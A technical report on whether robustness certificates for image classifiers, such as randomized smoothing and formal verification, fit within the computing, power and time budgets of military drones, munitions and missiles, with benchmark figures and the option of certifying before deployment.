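# Can certified robust models run on drones, munitions and other low-power military hardware?

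## What a robustness certificate is and why it costs computing time

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a stated size to a particular input can alter the label a classifier gives it. A classifier is a machine-learning model that takes an input, such as a camera image, and returns one label from a fixed list. Researchers developed certificates over the past decade, mainly for image recognition, after they found that tiny deliberate changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. Armed forces have a use for this guarantee because an enemy has reason to fool a drone or guided munition that recognises objects by camera. But these machines carry small computers with limited power, and computing a certificate can take anything from one run of the network, called a pass, to 100,000 passes.

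### Adversarial examples

Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies their use as evasion attacks. The attacker changes the class a model assigns to an input, often to any class they choose, with an alteration so small that a person may not see it. In 2013, two groups independently worked out how to find such alterations efficiently. A network's gradients show how its output responds to each pixel, so an attacker can use them to shift every pixel at once in the most damaging direction. Attacks can also use physical objects, and NIST's examples include printed eyeglass frames that defeat face recognition and black and white stickers that fool a road-sign classifier. The attacker does not need a copy of the network, because an attack built on one network often works on another. Random noise almost never produces an adversarial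 example, so testing on noisy images gives little idea of how a model will perform against an attacker.

Most proposed defences have failed. NIST recounts one study that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that circumvented 13 published defences. It lists three classes that have held up: randomized smoothing, formal verification and adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. The first two produce certificates. Adversarial training offers no guarantee, because its user can show only that a particular attack failed, and a better one may be developed later.

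### Certified radius and certified accuracy

A certificate for a classifier f at an input x states that f gives the same label to every input within a distance r of x, called the certified radius. The radius is meaningful only for a chosen norm, or way of measuring the distance between two images, and this choice determines which inputs the certificate covers. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), describes the norms in common use. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The ℓ∞ norm (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single value, however many others change. For an input of two numbers, the inputs within an ℓ2 radius fill a circle and those within an ℓ∞ radius fill a square.

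If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 covers a change of one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or of 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. It covers much smaller changes when measured in ℓ∞. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) converts a smoothing certificate's ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius by dividing it by the square root of the number of input values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of about two-thirds of one brightness step. Stickers fall outside both radii. For example, a patch of 20 by 20 pixels that shifts every colour value by half the scale has an ℓ2 size of about 17, several times larger than the radii discussed here.

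A certificate also doesn't show that the label is right. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that it establishes only stability. If a model is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate means it will stay confidently wrong about everything near that image. They also distinguish robustness from certifiability. A network may be very hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it. A simple linear classifier is easy to certify, but the certified radii may be tiny. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. This share always falls as the radius grows.

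### Randomized smoothing

The best-known way to get a certificate is randomized smoothing. Others had proposed it earlier, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact guarantee that people now use. It starts from any ordinary network, the base classifier f. Take the input x, add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and ask f for a label. Do this for all possible noise, and the label that comes up most often is the answer of a new model, the smoothed classifier g:

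g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + noise) = c)

Write p for the probability of that top class. Whenever p is above one half, g gives the same answer everywhere within an ℓ2 radius of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations: 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 if the base classifier picks the same class on 90% of noisy copies, and 1.16 if it does so on 99%.

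The formula comes from a worst-case argument. If an attacker moves the input by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Nobody knows the shape of the base classifier's decision regions, so Cohen and colleagues find the worst shape consistent with p, which is a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. For that shape, the probability of the top class drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p). This bound is tight, meaning that nobody can prove a larger radius if p is all they know about the base classifier.

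Because the argument assumes nothing about the network, smoothing works on large ones, and in 2019 it was the only certified defence shown to be feasible on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The guarantee applies only to g, so a drone that runs the base classifier once per frame, without noise or voting, has no certificate. The base classifier must also recognise objects in very noisy images, which in practice means training it on such images. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report that a smoothed ImageNet network had an accuracy of 0.4% when trained without noise and 56.5% when trained with it.

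More noise allows a larger certified radius but lowers accuracy. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues reached 67% plain accuracy on ImageNet and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. With σ = 1.0, plain accuracy fell to 44%, and certified accuracy was 19% at radius 2.0 and 12% at radius 3.0. Later methods do better. In a comparison by Lin and colleagues, the strongest method that still samples noisy images certified 50% of ImageNet test images at radius 1.0, against 35% for the original method. Both took about two minutes per image.

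### Estimating the probability

Certification takes minutes because it has to estimate p, the probability of the top class under noise. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, since that would mean adding up the network's answers over every possible noise pattern. Instead, the method draws n noisy copies of the input, runs the base classifier on each and counts the votes. The observed share of votes is only an estimate of p, and if it is too high, the radius could be too large and the guarantee false.

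So the procedure replaces p with a lower bound, L, that is very probably below it, usually the Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. If the top class got k of n votes, L is the value of p at which the probability of getting k or more votes is α. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, gives α = 0.001 and n = 100,000 as standard practice. The certified radius is then σ × Φ⁻¹(L), and the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a radius within which g is not robust. The certificate is therefore probabilistic, unlike deterministic certificates, which have no such failure rate. Voráček also shows that the Clopper-Pearson bound is somewhat conservative, so the standard procedure understates the radius a little.

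### Prediction is cheap and certification is not

Cohen and colleagues give two separate procedures for a smoothed classifier. Much confusion about cost comes from mixing them up.

To predict a label, the procedure runs the base classifier on n noisy copies of the input, typically about 100, and compares the two classes with the most votes. It returns the leading class if a test at error rate α rules out that the two are equally likely, and otherwise abstains. At α = 0.001, the leader needs about 67 of 100 votes if only two classes receive votes. With many classes it can need fewer, because the test compares it only with the runner-up. For example, 45 votes against 12 is enough when the rest are spread across other classes.

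Certification returns a label and a radius. It first uses a small batch, again about 100 passes, to guess the top class. It then draws a fresh batch, usually of 100,000 passes, and computes L for that class alone. Using the same votes for both steps would bias the class's measured share upwards. If L is one half or less, the procedure abstains. The 45 votes that are enough for a prediction are therefore too few for a certificate, and even 67 of 100 give an L of only about 0.51 and a radius of about 0.03σ.

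| | Prediction | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A label, or abstention | A label and a radius, or abstention |
| Usual number of passes | About 100 | 100 + 100,000 |
| Time per ImageNet image (Cohen and colleagues, one desktop graphics card) | 0.15 seconds | 110 seconds |
| What holds with probability 99.9% | The procedure abstains or returns the smoothed classifier's label | The procedure abstains, or the smoothed classifier's label is constant within the radius |

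Prediction from a small number of passes works well on ordinary images. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, prediction from 100 passes was right on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 passes and 1% with 10,000, but accuracy rose only to 69%. The smoothed classifier gets most of the images on which the 100-pass vote abstained wrong.

Certification only measures robustness. If g is constant within a radius of 0.8 around an image, it is constant whether or not anyone runs 100,000 passes to find out. Under any attack inside that radius, a device that runs only the 100-pass vote will still, with probability at least 99.9%, either return the label g gives to the clean image or abstain. But the vote does not measure the radius, so the device cannot distinguish an image with a radius of 0.8 from one with a radius of 0.01, and cannot hold back a decision because the margin is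 thin.

An opponent can also exploit the abstentions. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays just inside the true radius can reduce the top class to barely more than half of the votes. The label of g stays the same, but 100 votes are no longer enough to settle it, so the device abstains repeatedly. Abstaining may be the safer way for a targeting system to fail, but it may not be for a system that has to avoid an obstacle.

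### Why the count is so high

The need for 100,000 passes follows from the lower bound, and the best possible case shows it most clearly. Suppose the base classifier returns the same class on every noisy copy, without exception. The true p might then be 1 and the true radius infinite. But n unanimous votes cannot prove that p is 1. If p were slightly smaller, n votes in a row would still have a probability of pⁿ, and only values that make pⁿ smaller than α are out of the running. The lower bound is therefore

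L = α^(1/n)

and the largest radius that n passes can ever certify is σ × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For α = 0.001:

| Passes, all in agreement | Lower bound L | Largest certified radius | The same for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |

With ten passes, a unanimous vote is barely enough to show that the class has a majority. As n increases, the gap between L and 1 shrinks roughly as 6.9/n, but the radius grows much more slowly because Φ⁻¹ rises slowly as that gap closes. Going from 100 passes to 1,000 adds 0.96σ, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds 0.61σ. A radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ would take about 24 million. Tolerating more error does not help much. At α = 0.01, the limit for 100 passes rises only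 from 1.50σ to 1.70σ.

With σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 29% of ImageNet images at radius 1.5 and none at 2.0, which is just past the limit of 1.91. Some of those images may well have been robust at 2.0, but 100,000 passes were too few to prove it.

The number of votes also limits the radius when the vote is nearly unanimous. If the top class wins 99 of 100 votes, L is about 0.91 and the radius is 1.35σ. If it wins 99,000 of 100,000, L is about 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ. The top class wins 99% of the votes in both cases, so the radius differs only because more votes make the estimate more certain.

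The table also shows that 100 passes are enough to certify a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.5 on images where the votes are close to unanimous. The 100,000 figure is a research convention suited to plotting certified accuracy at every radius, and several methods stop sampling earlier when the question is narrower.

### What it costs in time

The 110 seconds that Cohen and colleagues report for an ImageNet image works out at about a millisecond per pass on a desktop graphics card from 2018. Newer hardware has helped less than one might expect, partly because networks have grown too. Lin and colleagues, running a more recent network on a data-centre processor, measured 123.5 seconds for an ImageNet image and 9.8 seconds for an image from CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small low-power computer that fits in a robot, the same procedure took between 33 and 92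 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, depending on the network. Small devices take longer because each pass is slower and because they have too little memory and parallel hardware to process many noisy copies at once.

The procedure estimates p from scratch for every image, so none of this work carries over from one image to the next. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) puts the time needed to certify the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at more than 1,500 hours on one graphics card. That is acceptable in a laboratory but too slow for a camera that delivers many frames per second.

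### Certificates without sampling

Several methods give deterministic certificates without a vote. Lipschitz-bounded networks are built to limit how much they can magnify a change in the input, so the gap between the two highest class scores gives a radius from a single pass. Interval bound methods pass a range of possible pixel values through the network, layer by layer, and check whether the top class still scores highest for the whole range. Formal verifiers treat the network as a system of constraints and search for either a proof that no input within the radius changes the label or a counterexample.

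Verifiers that always reach a verdict must solve a problem that is NP-complete for common types of network, which means that the worst-case running time of every known algorithm explodes as the network grows. Brau and colleagues conclude that these verifiers are too slow for real-time use on any network of interesting size, and that the faster, approximate ones are still too slow. The field's annual contest supports their conclusion. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tools ran on rented cloud servers, the most popular of which had 32 processor cores, 128 gigabytes of memory and a data-centre graphics card. Most of the image networks had at most a few million parameters. One benchmark used vision transformers, a modern type of image network, cut down to fewer than 80,000 parameters, and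 still allowed 100 seconds per image.

Interval and Lipschitz bounds take far less computation than smoothing. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, the computation they need grows with network size in the same way as a single smoothing pass, but smoothing repeats that pass for every sample. The bounds are loose on ordinary networks, so a useful radius requires a network built or trained for the purpose. Li and colleagues found such methods working on small images at a time when smoothing already handled full-size photographs.

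Testers can run any of these procedures on recorded images, with no time limit, and report a certified accuracy. But each certificate covers only one input and its neighbourhood, so the certificates from testing don't cover a new frame that a drone's camera takes over a battlefield. Lin and colleagues argue that safety-critical systems such as robots and autonomous vehicles need their decisions certified at the point of use. Whether military hardware can do that depends on which of these computations it can run on board, within the available time and SWaP (size, weight and power): the 100-pass vote, the 100,000-pass certificate, the single-pass bound or the formal proof.

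## How much computing a drone or munition can spend on one decision

Savva, Demirel and colleagues (2026) write in *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems* that methods for making models robust add more computation than small devices in the field can handle. They work on GuardAI, a European research project on AI for drones, cars and mobile networks. Whether they are right depends on the method and the platform, since a quadcopter with a 5-watt circuit board has much less power for computing than a vehicle with a generator.

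### The two budget equations

Three measurements describe how fast and how efficiently a processor runs a network. Latency is the time from receiving an input to giving an answer. Throughput is the number of passes per second when the processor always has work waiting. Energy per pass is the power draw divided by the throughput, in joules, where one watt is one joule per second. The budget for a decision then follows from two equations:

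passes per decision = time allowed ÷ time per pass

energy per decision = passes × joules per pass

A processor that completes 1,000 passes a second and draws 10 watts uses 10 millijoules per pass. If the drone has half a second to decide, the processor can run 500 passes, which use 5 joules in total.

The time per pass depends on how the images arrive. The industry consortium MLCommons (2026) measures it in several ways in its MLPerf speed tests. In the single-stream test, the processor gets each image only after it has finished the last one. In the offline test, it gets all the images at once and can process many together. On the Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots and vehicles, a standard image classifier takes 0.64 milliseconds per image in the single-stream test, or about 1,560 images a second, but processes 6,424 a second in the offline test.

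Randomized smoothing benefits from the higher rate because all the noisy copies of an image are available from the start, so the processor can load the network's weights once and apply them to a whole batch. A method that needs only one pass has no batch and takes the full 0.64 milliseconds. Single-stream results also understate the worst case. The rules in MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* define the published latency as the 90th percentile, so one pass in ten may take longer.

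### What the platforms carry

The smallest machines are first-person-view attack drones, quadcopters that a soldier steers into a target by video link. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the vision modules that Ukrainian companies add to them. A module is usually smaller than a bar of soap and contains a chip, its software and sometimes a camera. The companies train small networks on small datasets because the chips are cheap and slow.

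Auterion's *Datasheet* for its Skynode S board gives unusually complete figures for this class. The board weighs 14 grams and its heatsink another 24. It has four processor cores of a type common in phones, 4 gigabytes of memory, and a neural processing unit (a circuit for running neural networks) rated at 2.3 TOPS, or trillion operations per second. It draws 4 to 6 watts with the main processor under load. These boards are going to the front. Auterion and the Ukrainian drone maker Skyfall began delivering 50,000 Shrike drones with Skynode S in July 2026, according to Janes (2026).

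Some Russian attack drones carry much more powerful computers. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, reports that the V2U, which searches for and selects targets on its own, uses a Chinese minicomputer built around an NVIDIA Jetson Orin module. The Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing drone, has also carried a Jetson Orin. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarises a *New York Times* investigation of a Molniya that crashed in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Operators had launched it towards a petrol station, but onboard software chose the final aim point. NVIDIA does not sell the module in Russia, but Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that buyers can get it through resale markets.

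The seven modules in the Jetson Orin family differ a lot in memory and power. NVIDIA lists the Orin Nano with 4 or 8 gigabytes of memory and power settings from 7 to 25 watts, the Orin NX with 8 or 16 gigabytes and 10 to 40 watts, and the standard AGX Orin with 32 or 64 gigabytes and 15 to 60 watts. The advertised speeds need halving for most purposes because they are for "sparse" networks, in which half of the weights are zero. NVIDIA rates the 8-gigabyte Orin Nano at up to 67 TOPS for sparse networks but 33 for ordinary "dense" ones.

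Reconnaissance drones use the same family. CSIS reports that Quantum Systems has more than 500 of its Vector drones in Ukraine, with Jetson Orin computers that process images during flight. The finished computer weighs far more than the bare module. Defense Advancement's *NDAA-Compliant Software-Defined Ecosystem For Next-Generation Robotics & Autonomous Vehicle Platforms* lists an add-on unit for larger drones at 209 grams, more than five times the weight of a Skynode S with its heatsink. The add-on unit uses the Jetson Xavier NX, an older module rated at 21 TOPS.

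Missiles are the least documented class. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026) reports a Jetson Orin in the S-71 Monochrome, an air-launched cruise missile. The agency infers only that the missile may use AI. Vehicles and ground stations can carry an AGX Orin or, with a generator, a desktop graphics card.

### How long a decision can take

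CSIS notes that analysing live video means processing 30 or more frames a second, so a processor that labels every frame has at most about 33 milliseconds for each.

A weapon that needs to identify its target only once has more time, limited by the distance at which it locks on. Ukrainian recognition software could once lock on at 300 metres. CSIS now puts the average distance at 1 kilometre in combat, and the maximum at 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. A quadcopter flying at 100 km/h covers a kilometre in 36 seconds. AeroVironment's *2025 Product Catalog* (2026) lists a 15-kilogram anti-armour munition that can loiter for more than 40 minutes and then sprint at 185 km/h. At that speed it covers a kilometre in 19 seconds and 300 metres in 6. A cruise missile at 800 km/h would need less than 5 seconds for the kilometre. Only part of this time is usable, because the weapon has to accept or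 reject the target while it can still turn away.

A designer can allow seconds instead of milliseconds for a decision by having a fast tracker follow the object from frame to frame while a slower computation works on one stored image. But the certificate would apply only to the stored image. After one second at sprint speed, the munition is 51 metres closer and its camera captures a different image.

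| Platform | Computer | Power | Memory | Time for one decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack drone | Skynode S | 4–6 W | 4 GB | 33 ms per frame, or up to about 36 s from lock-on at 1 km |
| Larger attack or reconnaissance drone | Orin Nano or Orin NX | 7–40 W | 4–16 GB | 33 ms per frame; a reconnaissance drone can keep watching for minutes |
| Loitering munition or cruise missile | Mostly unpublished; a Jetson Orin in the S-71 | Unpublished | Unpublished | About 5 to 19 s from 1 km |
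| Vehicle or ground station | AGX Orin or larger | 15–60 W or more | 32–64 GB or more | 33 ms per frame, or minutes if a person is reviewing a stored image |

The times in seconds are upper limits calculated from speed and distance. The makers do not publish decision times.

### Speed and energy in benchmarks

The usual yardstick is ResNet-50, a classifier from 2015 that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. Cohen and colleagues also used it as the base classifier in their ImageNet tests. NVIDIA's *Jetson Benchmarks* gives its MLPerf v3.1 results, published in September 2023, for two Orin modules. These results are still relevant because NVIDIA has extended the product line to 2032 and Orin modules were being found in new Russian weapons in August 2026. Hailo's *The World’s Best Performing AI Processor for Edge Devices* gives the maker's own figures for the Hailo-8, an accelerator chip that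 works alongside a separate small computer.

| Processor, running ResNet-50 | Passes per second | Power | Energy per pass | Passes in one video frame (33 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGX Orin, full speed | 6,424 | not given | not given | 214 |
| AGX Orin, efficiency setting | 3,526 | 23.6 W | 6.7 mJ | 118 |
| Orin NX, full speed | 2,641 | not given | not given | 88 |
| Orin NX, efficiency setting | 1,682 | 15.0 W | 8.9 mJ | 56 |
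| Hailo-8 | 1,372 | 3.6 W | 2.6 mJ | 46 |
| Skynode S (estimate) | about 120 | 4–6 W | about 40 mJ | 4 |

The last row is an extrapolation. At full speed, the Orin NX and the Hailo-8 both complete about 53 passes a second per dense TOPS, and multiplying that ratio by the 2.3 TOPS of Skynode S gives the estimate. Auterion gives no benchmark to check the estimate against.

Hailo's energy figure is probably too favourable in comparison with NVIDIA's, which covers the whole system. If the 3.6 watts cover only the accelerator, a small host computer would add around 2 watts and bring energy use to about 4 millijoules per pass, still less than half of what the Orin NX uses.

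NVIDIA does not state the numerical precision of its results, but the test almost certainly used 8-bit numbers. ResNet-50 needs about 8 billion operations per image, so processing 2,641 images a second takes about 21 trillion operations a second, and the graphics processor in the Orin NX can do only 15 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic. Storing and computing a network in low-precision numbers, such as 8-bit ones, is called quantization. It makes the network faster and smaller but slightly changes its outputs, so the figures in the table apply to a certified model only if the certificate covers the 8-bit version.

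Larger networks sharply reduce these budgets. The Hailo-8 runs a standard-size vision transformer, a more modern kind of classifier, at 168 passes a second. Each pass uses 18 millijoules, seven times as much as ResNet-50. On the 8-gigabyte Orin Nano, NVIDIA measured 98 passes a second for a similar transformer in 16-bit arithmetic, or three passes per video frame.

Object detectors, which find objects in a frame and draw boxes around them, can use even more energy. The AGX Orin ran RetinaNet, until recently the MLPerf edge test for detection, at 149 frames a second. In the Orin's efficiency setting, each frame took 0.3 joules, about 45 times the energy of a ResNet-50 pass. Newer detectors are more efficient, and MLCommons has replaced RetinaNet with YOLO11, from the YOLO ("you only look once") family. The first YOLO detector, in 2015, made real-time detection possible by finding and labelling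 every object in a single pass, whereas earlier detectors such as R-CNN needed thousands of passes per image.

A drone that runs its model repeatedly to get a certificate would add back some of that computing. The approach that needs the least computing is probably to run the detector once, cut out the object it finds, and run only a small classifier many times on the cut-out. The ResNet-50 figures are a fair guide to how much computing this would take. But the certificate would apply only to the label of the cut-out, so an attacker could still stop the detector from finding the object at all.

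Even for ResNet-50, the table gives the speed of carefully tuned software. Lin and colleagues' certification times on an Orin Nano work out to about 1,100 to 3,000 passes a second, but the MLPerf test's images had 49 times as many pixels as theirs. The networks also differed, so the comparison is rough, but research code evidently gets much less out of the hardware than NVIDIA's code does.

### What else needs the processor

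None of these machines can give all its computing time to a certificate, because recognition alone requires the software to detect objects, classify them and track them as they move. In *YOLO26 at ~5 W*, Dubinsky measured how fast small computers run the detection stage. With the whole system drawing about 5 watts, the smallest version of a current YOLO detector ran at 84 frames a second on a Hailo-8 and 57 on a Jetson. At 30 frames a second, it would occupy the Hailo-8 for a little over a third of the time and the Jetson for about half. The medium version, which is more accurate, ran at only 27 and 18 frames a second, so it could not keep up with a camera running at 30 even with the processor to itself.

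Hailo advertises 242 frames a second for a medium YOLO detector on the same chip, nine times the rate Dubinsky got. The detectors were different versions, and moving images in and out of the accelerator also takes time. Still, the gap is a reason to treat any maker's figure as an upper limit.

Navigation also uses processor time. Jammers often block satellite positioning, so many drones navigate by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. According to Tom's Hardware, the Jetson modules that investigators recovered from Molniya drones held terrain images for this purpose as well as the code for recognising targets. In a method that Savva and colleagues describe for drones and cars, neural networks extract features from the camera image and from a satellite image of the area, and a further step aligns the two to correct the position. They also run a second detector on infrared images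 and merge its results with those from the ordinary camera. On a set of drone photographs, this raised detection accuracy from 40% to 53%. A designer with spare processor time may well use it for a second detector rather than for certification.

Compressing video for the operator can also take processor time. The larger Orin modules and Skynode S have dedicated circuits for this, but the Orin Nano does not, so a standard high-definition stream occupies one or two of its six main processor cores.

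The budget equation therefore needs one more factor:

passes per decision = time allowed × free share of the processor ÷ time per pass

If half its computing capacity is free, an Orin NX in its efficiency setting can run 28 passes of ResNet-50 per video frame, or about 840 if the decision can take a second. With half its capacity free, a Skynode S can run two passes per frame, or about 60 in a second.

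### Heat and memory

A processor turns almost all the power it draws into heat, and a small airframe has little room to get rid of that heat. This is why the heatsink makes up nearly two-thirds of the weight of a Skynode S, and why makers offer lower power settings, which slow the chip down. In the MLPerf results, the AGX Orin lost 45% of its speed in the efficiency setting and the Orin NX lost 36%.

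NVIDIA has also released a software update that speeds up the Orin Nano and Orin NX. On the 8-gigabyte Orin Nano, it raises the graphics processor's clock from 625 to 1,020 megahertz, which took the vision transformer from 98 to 158 passes a second. But the highest setting has no power cap, and the module lowers its clock speed when it exceeds the power its cooling can handle. NVIDIA advises customers to check that their cooling is adequate and to define their own power setting. A certificate that takes 30 milliseconds on a cool test bench may therefore take longer on a hot day, and a designer has to plan for the slower rate.

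A munition on its final approach can briefly use more power than its cooling could sustain. If the 24-gram heatsink is aluminium, it absorbs about 22 joules per degree of warming, so an extra 5 watts for the last 30 seconds would heat it by only 7 degrees, even without airflow. Wear hardly matters, because NVIDIA specifies the Orin Nano for five years of continuous operation and chip temperatures up to 105 °C, and a loitering munition flies for less than an hour. A munition could therefore in principle save its highest power setting for the moment of decision, while a reconnaissance drone that examines every frame for a whole flight is limited to the processing rate its cooling can sustain.

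Memory limits the size of the network and the number of copies in a batch, but not the total number of passes. A 224 by 224 colour image takes 150 kilobytes in 8-bit form, so 100 noisy copies need 15 megabytes. The intermediate results inside ResNet-50 take one or two megabytes per copy, or up to 200 megabytes for the batch. That fits in the 4 gigabytes of a Skynode S, though the operating system, detector, maps and video also need memory. Storing all 100,000 copies at once would take 15 gigabytes, even without the intermediate results, so the processor has to generate them in batches, count the votes from each batch and discard the copies.

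Memory speed matters at least as much as capacity, because a processor does no useful work while it waits for data, whatever its TOPS rating. The 4-gigabyte Orin Nano can move 34 gigabytes a second at its original settings, and the AGX Orin can move 205.

### Why time runs out before energy

Even a very long computation uses little energy compared with flight. By the budget equations, 100,000 passes of ResNet-50 on an Orin NX in its efficiency setting take 59 seconds and 890 joules. AeroVironment's munition loiters at 113 km/h. If its wings produce ten times as much lift as drag, a reasonable guess for a small aircraft, it needs about 460 watts of thrust power to stay in the air at that speed, so 890 joules would keep it flying for about two seconds. During the 59 seconds of computation, however, it would fly almost 1.9 kilometres, nearly double the average distance at which Ukrainian drones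 recognise a target.

The same holds for the flight as a whole. A 15-watt computer running for all 40 minutes would use 36 kilojoules, against about 1.1 megajoules for thrust, shortening the flight by roughly 3%. Halving the energy per pass without making passes faster would therefore help a munition very little. A faster processor that used twice the energy would be worth having, as long as the airframe could carry it and keep it cool.

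### Where public figures are missing

The evidence on military processors comes mostly from Russian wreckage. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* counts 705 AI-relevant components in recovered Russian unmanned systems, mainly commercial electronics that also have civilian uses. A lawyer's blog post, *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026), reports nine NVIDIA entries in the Ukrainian government's public database of weapon parts. The entries cover seven types of weapon, including Lancet loitering munitions and Geran-2 long-range attack drones. Civilian data sheets are therefore a sound guide to the processors in at least some weapons in use.

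Reports often name only the Jetson Orin family, not the specific module. The slowest module has a dense rating of 10 TOPS and the fastest about 137, so the number of passes a weapon could run is uncertain by a factor of about 14. The power setting adds to this uncertainty. Ukrainian investigators could read the Molniya's unencrypted software, and they found the list of objects it was trained to attack. The size of its network, its frame rate and the share of the processor left idle would be better evidence of whether it could also compute a certificate, but none of these is public.

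Even less is known about Western missiles. Manufacturers advertise range, speed, endurance and optics, but rarely the processor in the seeker. Many seekers use infrared or radar, while the benchmarks here use ordinary colour photographs. An infrared image has one value per pixel instead of three, but this saves little computing because only the first layer of the network handles the raw pixels.

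## The case for certifying before deployment and not on board

A programme can avoid the time limits of flight by computing its certificates on the ground before it fields the model. Certification then becomes a kind of testing that engineers do once for each software version, on whatever computers they can buy or rent, and the drone carries only the finished model.

*Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100x Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) sets out the pre-deployment procedure for randomized smoothing. Testers sample images from the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system has to work. For a drone, these might be a type of terrain, a season and a range of altitudes. The testers compute a certified radius for each image, compare the radii with a preset acceptance criterion, and field the model if it passes.

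### What testers can do that a drone cannot

Only testers can measure certified accuracy, because it counts only correct labels and they have images that people have already labelled. Nobody has labelled the images a model receives in flight, and Brau and colleagues write that no current method comes close to providing the right label at the moment of decision.

Testers who find small radii for, say, vehicles under camouflage netting can also add such images to the training data, retrain the model and measure again. A drone that computes the same small radius a kilometre from its target can use it only to decide whether to go ahead or hold back, which has some value but doesn't improve the model.

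The protection comes from the 100-pass vote, so measuring the radius on board wouldn't make the drone harder to fool either. An Orin NX with half its capacity free can run the vote in about an eighth of a second.

Statistical errors also matter less in a test than on board, where an attack could depend on a single false certificate. Each smoothing certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius. Among 50,000 test images, that means at most 50 false certificates on average, which would shift the certified accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

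The result of certification before deployment depends heavily on the acceptance criterion. Seferis and colleagues focus mainly on the average radius over the whole test set, which can hide weak spots. A model with a radius of 2.0 on half the images and zero on the other half has an average of 1.0. Certified accuracy at a fixed radius avoids this problem, but a demanding threshold might rule out every current model. On ImageNet, the best sampling method that Lin and colleagues compared certified only half of the images at radius 1.0. A weapon that only has to distinguish a handful of vehicle types might do better, because that task is easier than sorting photographs into 1,000 categories.

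### What 50,000 certificates cost

With m test images and n noisy copies of each, the network has to run m × n times. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, and the usual n is 100,000, which makes five billion passes. Park and colleagues work out the time from the roughly 110 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues needed on their desktop graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti:

50,000 images × 110 seconds = 5.5 million seconds ≈ 1,530 GPU-hours

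A GPU-hour is one graphics card running for one hour, so a single card would need about nine weeks. Each image is a separate job, so 100 cards would finish in 15 hours. At around 250 watts per card, the whole run uses about 380 kilowatt-hours, which costs well under $100 in most places. Renting the cards at $3 an hour each would cost less than $5,000. Spread over 50,000 drones, the size of the Shrike order, that is 110 seconds of one card's time per drone.

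Many tests could use fewer images. If the true certified accuracy is near 50%, a random sample of 10,000 images estimates it to within about one percentage point, and a sample of 1,000 to within about three. The smaller sample takes 31 GPU-hours. But the images have to be independent. Ten thousand consecutive frames from one flight look much alike, so they provide little information about certified accuracy in other places or weather.

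Seferis and colleagues point out that testers have to produce new certificates whenever the network changes. A programme that updated its model every month and certified 50,000 images each time would need about 18,000 GPU-hours a year, or two GPUs running almost continuously. Weekly updates would take nine GPUs. Seferis and colleagues also show that testers can use far fewer passes per image and still certify a radius that is only somewhat smaller, which would reduce the number of GPU-hours needed.

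By the same arithmetic, the full procedure is too slow to run in flight. A camera at 30 frames a second produces 72,000 frames in 40 minutes, more than the ImageNet validation set contains, and certifying them all would take the desktop card 2,200 hours. Certifying even one frame would take too long for most weapons, since the 100,000 passes would take an Orin NX about a minute.

### Formal verifiers as test equipment

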